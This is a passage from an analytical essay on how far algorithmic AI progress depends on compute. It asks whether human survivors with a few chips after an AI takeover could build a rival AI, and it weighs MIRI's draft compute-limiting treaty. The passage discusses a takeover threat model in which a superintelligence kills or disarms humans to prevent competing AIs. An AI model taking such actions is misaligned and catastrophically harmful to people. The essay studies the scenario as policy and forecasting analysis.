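Ryan Greenblatt expects a smaller loss. He thinks that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast, which corresponds to a weight on compute of a little under 0.5. Kwa cites a similar estimate from Greenblatt, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Under those weights, if coding agents made Anthropic's researchers 2.83 times as productive, which is one of Kwa's estimates, and compute stayed the same, research and development as a whole would be only 1.77 times as fast.

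Greenblatt's number is a judgement, but there are reasons to think that shares of spending overstate the importance of compute. AI companies may buy chips in advance to serve future customers, or get them through partnerships at prices that differ from the market's. They may also be unable to hire and train good people as fast as they can buy hardware. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times from twice as many chips, even though it spent more on chips. If that is roughly right, the company's budget is a poor guide to what its researchers need.

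All these estimates assume human researchers. Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems did all the work, a fivefold cut in compute would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because running the researchers would also take chips. A small group that used stored models as researchers would have the same problem, since a chip running a model is not available for experiments.

### Whether compute sets a hard limit

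Most of the debate about σ concerns AI companies whose supply of automated researchers might soon become almost unlimited. If ρ is negative, extra researchers can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips only up to a limit. With equal weights on labour and compute, the limit is 2^(1/|ρ|) times the starting speed, which is about 6 for a ρ of −0.4, 32 for −0.2, and 1,024 for −0.1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ is 0, there is no limit.

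Sceptics of rapid self-improvement have used an estimate from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that this is too pessimistic for AI. He reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

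Davidson's main reason is that the low limits seem implausible. With unlimited excellent researchers, a company could design every experiment better, stop the unpromising ones early, improve every part of its software and do more with small runs. He finds it hard to believe that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts even a thirtyfold limit. Such methods would help a washing-machine factory far less.

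The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They expected the time needed for experiments to hold back progress, and guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If those figures were limits in the formula above, ρ would be between −1 and about −0.23, below Davidson's entire range. But the researchers also thought AI could get significantly more insight from limited compute, partly by eliminating subtle bugs. Human researchers can do some of that too, though more slowly.

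Some of Davidson's other arguments also apply to a small group. Factory studies usually cover short periods, before firms have reorganised their work. Over longer periods, firms find production methods that suit their inputs, and estimates of the elasticity move closer to one. A group with few chips and many years could likewise turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a group that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips.

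His argument from talent applies less well to a group of survivors. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. A company might achieve that by replacing its staff with better AI, but the survivors would have to work with whoever was there.

The history of the field is another reason to doubt that raw compute and labour are strong complements. In an online discussion of Davidson's essay, a reader pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one should have become a severe bottleneck and the other nearly useless, yet companies still pay heavily for both.

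The reader also imagined today's AI companies with nothing but an abacus. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the formula would predict that modern chips could speed up their research only about sixfold, which is absurd. Davidson replied that equal weights make sense only when neither input is already desperately scarce, as compute would be for a company with an abacus. But he found the argument from history fairly compelling, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

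He also noted that this argument is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. Compute and the largest training runs both grew enormously, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may hardly have changed. A sceptic can therefore accept the history and still hold that researchers and near-frontier experiments are strong complements. The same objection applies to Davidson's point about cheaper experiments, because a company that becomes more efficient usually trains a more capable model rather than the same one at lower cost.

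Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the main training run. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

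The second answer depends on whether we count all experiments worldwide or only those at the leading companies. A leading company that spends half as much on experiments as on its main training run can afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of that run's size, whether the run costs $1 million or $100 million. The worldwide total could fall while the companies making the discoveries ran as many experiments as before. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did, and Whitfill and Wu's data can't show it because Whitfill and Wu assumed that the number of experiments stayed constant.

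### The experiment nobody has published

Ho and Whitfill think there is little more to learn from economic models and patchy company data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much those researchers discover. This would remove the main problem with company data, which is that rich companies have more chips but also more, and often better, staff.

Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials of their own in 2025, but nobody appears to have published a result. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed randomly assigning labour and compute as an experiment companies could run, though an expensive one. It also suggested cheaper options, such as using AI agents instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A month later, *Efficiency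 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left experimental compute out of its model, but noted that such compute could be a strong complement to labour and hold back progress.

The closest thing so far to a test of how compute affects algorithmic progress is METR's trial of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. Every agent had 32 chips, so the trial doesn't measure how much less they would have found with four chips.

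Ho and Whitfill warn that testing whether discoveries work at the largest scale would require experiments at that scale, which few organisations can afford. This is much less of a problem for small models. Several teams of similar skill, some with one chip and others with a hundred, could work on a contest like the speedrun for a few months. The result would be better evidence about small groups than any current estimate of σ, though it would not settle how leading companies make progress.

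### A million times less compute

The formula can at least show how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a research organisation loses almost all its compute but none of its researchers, and that labour and compute start with equal weights. With both inputs set to 1 beforehand, and K the fraction of compute that remains, the research input is

F = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ)

For ρ = −0.2 and K = 10^(−6), K^ρ is 10^1.2, or about 15.8. The average of 15.8 and 1 is 8.4, and 8.4 to the power of −5 is about 1/42,000. The same calculation for other elasticities and smaller cuts gives the following:

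| Elasticity σ | ρ | Research input left after a fivefold cut | After a hundredfold cut | After a million-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 0.61 | 54% | 35% | About 1/3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 45% | 10% | 1/1,000 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 42% | 6% | 1/42,000 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No finite value | 20% | 1% | 1/1,000,000 |

The first three rows are so close after a fivefold cut that they might be impossible to tell apart even with good data, but after a million-fold cut the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 300,000. Evidence from ordinary budget changes is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of an extreme cut.

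The top row can't be right for an organisation with no compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, research input would still be about a third of its original level. Researchers could do some mathematics on paper, but they could not do a third of today's AI research without training any models.

The result also depends on the weight given to compute. In Cobb-Douglas, a million-fold cut in compute leaves about 1/500 of the research input under Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, and about 1/10,000 under Ho and Whitfill's 0.67. The effect on progress then depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, a fall in research input to 1/1,000 slows progress only about 32-fold at first, because a smaller research effort wastes a smaller share of its input.

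The elasticity also determines how much extra researchers would help. After the million-fold cut, a hundred times more researchers would raise research input tenfold under Cobb-Douglas, but by only about 20% if ρ is −0.2, Davidson's more pessimistic value.

All these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. The factory studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital. The AI companies greatly increased their compute while their staff, methods and models also changed, and none of them lost its chips while keeping its staff. Economists often assume a constant elasticity because it simplifies the mathematics, and there is no strong reason to expect it to stay constant over six orders of magnitude.

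If experimental compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, researchers in the early 2010s had less than a millionth of today's, and they still made important discoveries. By this rough comparison, a million-fold cut would not necessarily stop research. But those researchers were working in a young field, and later ones have already found many of the improvements that such small experiments could reveal.

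The result changes completely if near-frontier experiments are the right input. Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments and plans a main training run of 10^26 FLOP. It can run 1,000 experiments at 1% of that size. A group with a millionth of the compute has 10^21 FLOP a year for experiments. If its planned main run is also a millionth of the size, at 10^20 FLOP, it too can run 1,000 experiments at 1% of the size of its main run. Each would take about as long as one of the company's experiments, on a millionth of the hardware.

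If the number of experiments and the researchers stay the same, the research input does not fall, whatever the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 implies that a company would speed up very little by adding researchers without adding chips. The same version of the economic model implies that a group willing to build much smaller models would lose nothing by having fewer chips, although survivors would probably have lost most of their researchers too.

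The number of experiments is equal, but the chance of a discovery is not, because other people have probably searched more thoroughly for improvements to runs of 10^20 FLOP than to much larger ones.

The equality also disappears if the group saves up compute for a larger main run. If that run took 10^22 FLOP, an experiment at 1% of its size would take 10^20 FLOP, and the group could run ten a year instead of 1,000. To keep running 1,000, it would have to shrink each experiment to a ten-thousandth of the main run's size, and the results might not hold at full scale.

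## What human survivors with few chips could do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, discusses why such an AI would wipe people out rather than leave them alone. One possible motive is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, says that AIs might kill everyone deliberately, for example "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs".

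This motive only matters if the AI would otherwise let some people live. Scher and colleagues also think an AI with goals unrelated to people could kill everyone as a side effect, leaving nobody to do research. But if some people survived with a few chips, the AI would have to decide whether they were worth pursuing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people with little compute could still be dangerous. On the book's website, in reply to the objection *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they defend both a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person and a ban on research. They expect that building AI won't always take enormous computing power. Even if nobody could train new language models, they say, people could "in principle" study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent more efficient algorithms.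 They don't estimate how likely this is or how long it would take.

### What the group would need

Suppose the survivors have one server with eight H100s, the same hardware that speedrun contestants use. It has 640 gigabytes of fast memory and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes use. A small hydroelectric plant could supply that. A diesel generator would burn roughly 25,000 litres of fuel a year, which would be hard to supply for long.

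Storage is much less of a problem. The largest balanced training run the group could finish in a year would need about 580 billion tokens, which fit on a single hard drive. An archive 50 times larger, to allow for heavy filtering, would take a few more drives, as would the published papers, code and model weights. But someone would have to copy all of this before the takeover.

Finding skilled researchers would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If the number is 20,000 out of eight billion, a million survivors chosen at random would include two or three, and a community of 10,000 would probably include none. A group that prepared for a takeover could do much better by recruiting experts in advance.

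*Article IX*, from the treaty text on the book's website, cites an even smaller number: David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for human-level AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a leading model. But a small group wouldn't need anyone who could manage a run on 100,000 chips. Three students set a speedrun record, so the skills needed to research small models are probably much more common.

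### A year on eight chips

If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, they perform 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^23 FLOP a year. This estimate is fairly cautious. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would give 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

With 10^23 FLOP a year, the group could repeat the original Transformer experiments in under four hours. Nine innovations in Barnett's catalogue changed the calculation and fit under the GPT-2 cap, and the group could repeat the published experiments for all nine in about 15 days. Repeating DeepSeekMoE's experiments would take 14 months, and repeating those for all eight innovations from 2024 would take 11 years. These times exclude the original researchers' failed attempts.

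Training a large model from scratch is far beyond this budget. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Eight H100s would take about 380 years to do that. To match the model in one year, the survivors would need methods about 380 times as efficient as Meta's.

The table shows how many years it would take to reach that gain and two others at three rates of progress. The threefold-a-year rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models in general. The other two rates come from the small training runs that compared old and new designs and text. Those runs showed gains of 1.57-fold a year from better text and model recipes together, and 1.24-fold from better recipes alone.

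| Model to match | Training FLOP | Gain needed | Years at 3-fold | Years at 1.57-fold | Years at 1.24-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 | 5 | 13 | 28 |
| A model from one of the largest pretraining runs | About 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 8 | 19 | 40 |

These estimates are probably too low, because all three rates come from a worldwide field with thousands of researchers and far more chips. If the survivors progressed a tenth as fast on a logarithmic scale, each estimate would be ten times as long, and even the fastest route to matching Llama would take more than 50 years.

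However, the group would start with better methods than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after that model and did better on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Anyone with DeepSeek's paper and enough memory to use its design would have much of the 380-fold gain without discovering anything.

A few lucky discoveries could also matter more than the average rate of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Three independent discoveries of that size would together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 373, almost enough to match Llama. But the field has found very few improvements that large, so expecting a handful of people to find three would be optimistic.

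The survivors could also let the final run take longer than a year. Suppose the run would take R years with today's methods and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years of research, the run takes R/g^t years, so the total time is

t + R/g^t

The total time to match Llama is shortest when the final run lasts 1/ln(g) years. That is about 11 months at the threefold rate, 2.2 years at 1.57-fold and 4.6 years at 1.24-fold. Even at the slowest rate, the 4.6-year run only cuts the total from about 29 years to 25.

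The table leaves out memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, eight H100s can hold at most 40 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the calculations need memory too. An ordinary model sized for a run of 10^23 FLOP would have about 29 billion parameters, so it would fit. A mixture-of-experts model is much harder to fit because it has to store all its experts. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 17 times the server's fast memory. The group could keep some of the parameters in ordinary computer memory, but training would be slower, so it would struggle to use mixture-of-experts, one of the largest known efficiency gains.

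Matching any of these models would still not make the survivors a threat to a superintelligence. Survivors who had saved the weights of the openly published ones would not need to train them again. Nobody knows how much compute building a superintelligence would take, and a rival would also have to compete with one that already controlled most of the world's resources.

### Small models, tested at full size

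The survivors would have to choose between training the largest model they could and training many smaller ones, from which they would learn more. The table's figures are for models trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Size of each run | Parameters | Time on eight chips | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 90 million | 5 minutes | 100,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 900 million | 9 hours | 1,000 |
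| 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 1 year | 1 |

A group that only wanted a better model with 900 million parameters could test every idea at full size, so it wouldn't need to predict how ideas would perform in larger runs. With 1,000 runs a year, it could compare 100 ideas with the existing method and repeat each comparison five times. It could first screen many more ideas in smaller runs.

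Survivors with few chips would miss any new improvement that appears only in runs too large for their hardware. Methods of this kind that were already published would be less of a problem, since the survivors could read about them and know when to use them.

This limit matters because, according to Scher and colleagues, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which is purely a guess. A group limited to runs of 10^22 FLOP would need a 100,000-fold gain from improvements that work at that size. That would take about 10 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, 26 years at 1.57-fold and 54 years at 1.24-fold. These figures assume that the group could match the whole field's pace.

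The two goals also compete for the same chips. A group might spend ten years on small experiments and then begin a single run of 10^23 FLOP. That run would use a thousand times more compute than its 900-million-parameter test runs, so the group would again face the risk that its results might not hold at a larger scale. If a new method failed halfway through, the group would have lost six months of computing.

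Saved model weights would partly solve this problem. The survivors couldn't pretrain a very large model, but they could experiment with further training on one that a company had already pretrained. This would let them study methods that seem to work better on larger models, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. Memory would still limit the size of the model, unless they trained only a small set of added parameters.

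The draft treaty treats this kind of training as a risk, and caps further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. Eight H100s could reach that cap in about a year. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using the ones with public weights, but still feasible to prevent large modifications to them.

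### Stored models as researchers, teachers and objects of study

If the survivors had few experts, they might use saved models to do research, but the best models would leave little memory for experiments. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would take up about 500 of the server's 640 gigabytes. The group would have to keep switching between running the model and running experiments. A model with 32 billion parameters could run on one chip and leave seven for experiments, but it would be worse at research.

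Fable 5 produced the strongest results in automated speedrun research, but no fundamentally new method. Anthropic has not published the model's weights, so survivors would probably have to use open models that are several months behind.

This could change quickly if companies publish better models. Scher and colleagues warn that an AI able to automate much of AI research could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for restrictions on hardware. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable of that. Agents have since set speedrun records, which weakens that assessment. The survivors' prospects may therefore depend more on how good the last openly published model was before the takeover than on how many chips they have.

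Stored models would be more reliably useful as teachers, through distillation, though this would mostly transfer abilities that they already had.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a third use, which is studying how the models work inside. This takes little compute, since running a model once takes far less than training it. It also fits the view that progress comes from ideas. But there is little evidence that it leads to large efficiency gains. MIRI itself quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that the field did not understand how neural networks work. If thousands of well-equipped researchers have made little progress, a few survivors are unlikely to make much soon, though they might have decades to try.

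### Methods that companies keep secret

The survivors would have only what companies had published or what former employees remembered. Barnett's catalogue can't show how much they would lack, but it could be a lot, since company-specific methods made a difference of up to 61-fold in one comparison.

If companies have kept some large improvements secret, the survivors would start with less knowledge but have more left to find, because the published literature would be further from the limit than it looks. Knowing that a certain result was possible might also help them, as it helped the academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2. But a small group might never be able to test a method that a company found in large runs.

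### Chips that fail and nobody can replace

Chips would also wear out. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip is typically used for only a few years. This is partly because companies replace working chips with better ones, so survivors could keep theirs for longer. But they could not make new ones. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Scher and colleagues think that if all existing AI chips and the factories that make them disappeared, a whole country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

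Suppose a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. Half would be gone after six or seven years, and the eight chips would perform just under 10^24 FLOP over their lifetimes, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Without spares, the group could not complete any of the routes to large gains that take 20 or 30 years. Keeping eight chips running for 28 years would take about two dozen replacements, if chips in storage did not deteriorate. Other parts, such as power supplies and hard drives, would fail too.

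The survivors might be able to salvage gaming graphics cards, which are far more common than H100s. Nvidia's high-end RTX 4090 does about a sixth as many operations a second as an H100, so around 50 would match the server in raw speed. They have less memory and much slower connections, so they would suit many small experiments better than one large run. This is another reason for survivors to concentrate on small models.

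### Hiding from a superintelligence

Survivors who posed a threat would also have to avoid being found. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy for governments to locate 100,000 chips in one place and probably easy to locate 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to locate. Eight chips would therefore be hard for human investigators to find, although sales records, electricity use and informants would all help.

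A superintelligence could use the same clues, and would presumably be much better at combining them. It might already have the sales records. Ten kilowatts of heat is tiny compared with what a data centre gives off, but it could stand out in a region where few other machines were still running.

Hiding would also slow the research. If the group ran its chips only half the time, it would have half as much compute each year. It could spread the chips over several sites, but training a model across them would take fast connections or methods that need less communication, and any signals between sites might expose the group. The group would also lack the exchange of code and ideas that helped speedrun contestants.

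### A draft treaty as a parallel

No group has been in the survivors' position, but people who want to limit AI development have thought carefully about what others could do with few chips. The most detailed example is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of how such an agreement could work.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. It also requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The limits would therefore allow small experiments but make a secret run of prohibited size very slow.

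Scher and colleagues do not think these limits are enough, so the draft also bans some research on better algorithms. They rely mainly on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances like the Transformer, which would give little warning, and about ways of building AI that don't use deep learning and might need far less compute.

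Barnett, who helped write the draft, had also concluded from the catalogue of innovations that governments would probably need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as laws. *Article VIII* of the treaty text on the book's website would restrict research that makes AI development more efficient, as well as training methods designed for consumer hardware. The later MIRI draft is narrower and covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. Both would restrict the kind of work survivors would most need to do.

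Forethought replies that the case for the research ban is weaker if most gains depend on scale. The same ideas would then bring smaller gains under a hard cap, so the cap would work better than Scher and colleagues expect. Forethought estimates that if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

At that slower rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one H100 after a little over four years, instead of two and a half. The estimate is approximate because it uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. It may also overstate future progress, because almost all of the gain came from the one-off switch to Transformers. If efficiency rose only 1.24-fold a year, the limit would not have to fall to one chip for about 13 years.

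Forethought's argument is a good reason to expect the limits to last longer, but a weaker reason to drop the research ban altogether. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. Over 20 years, even a gain of 1.24-fold a year compounds to about 74-fold, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match one of 7.4 × 10^25 today. Forethought's estimate also leaves out most improvements in training text, which in small runs produced larger gains than better model recipes did. The limits would hold only if progress at small scale eventually almost stopped. That could happen, but nobody has demonstrated it.

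Still, the case for a research ban under the treaty does not show that a few survivors would be dangerous. Under the treaty, billions of people would still have computers, any of thousands of skilled researchers might make a discovery and share it, and factories could keep making chips. A group with eight ageing chips would have none of these advantages, so its progress would probably be much slower than the rate that worries Scher and colleagues.

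The draft also shows that preventing a rival would not require killing anyone. Its main measures are to find the chips, control new production and watch the people with the right skills. If human governments could do this reasonably well, a superintelligence in control of the world could probably do it better. It could confiscate the survivors' chips and leave them with little more than pencil and paper. Whether it would do so instead of killing them depends on its goals and on which option would take fewer resources, and research on algorithmic progress can't settle that.
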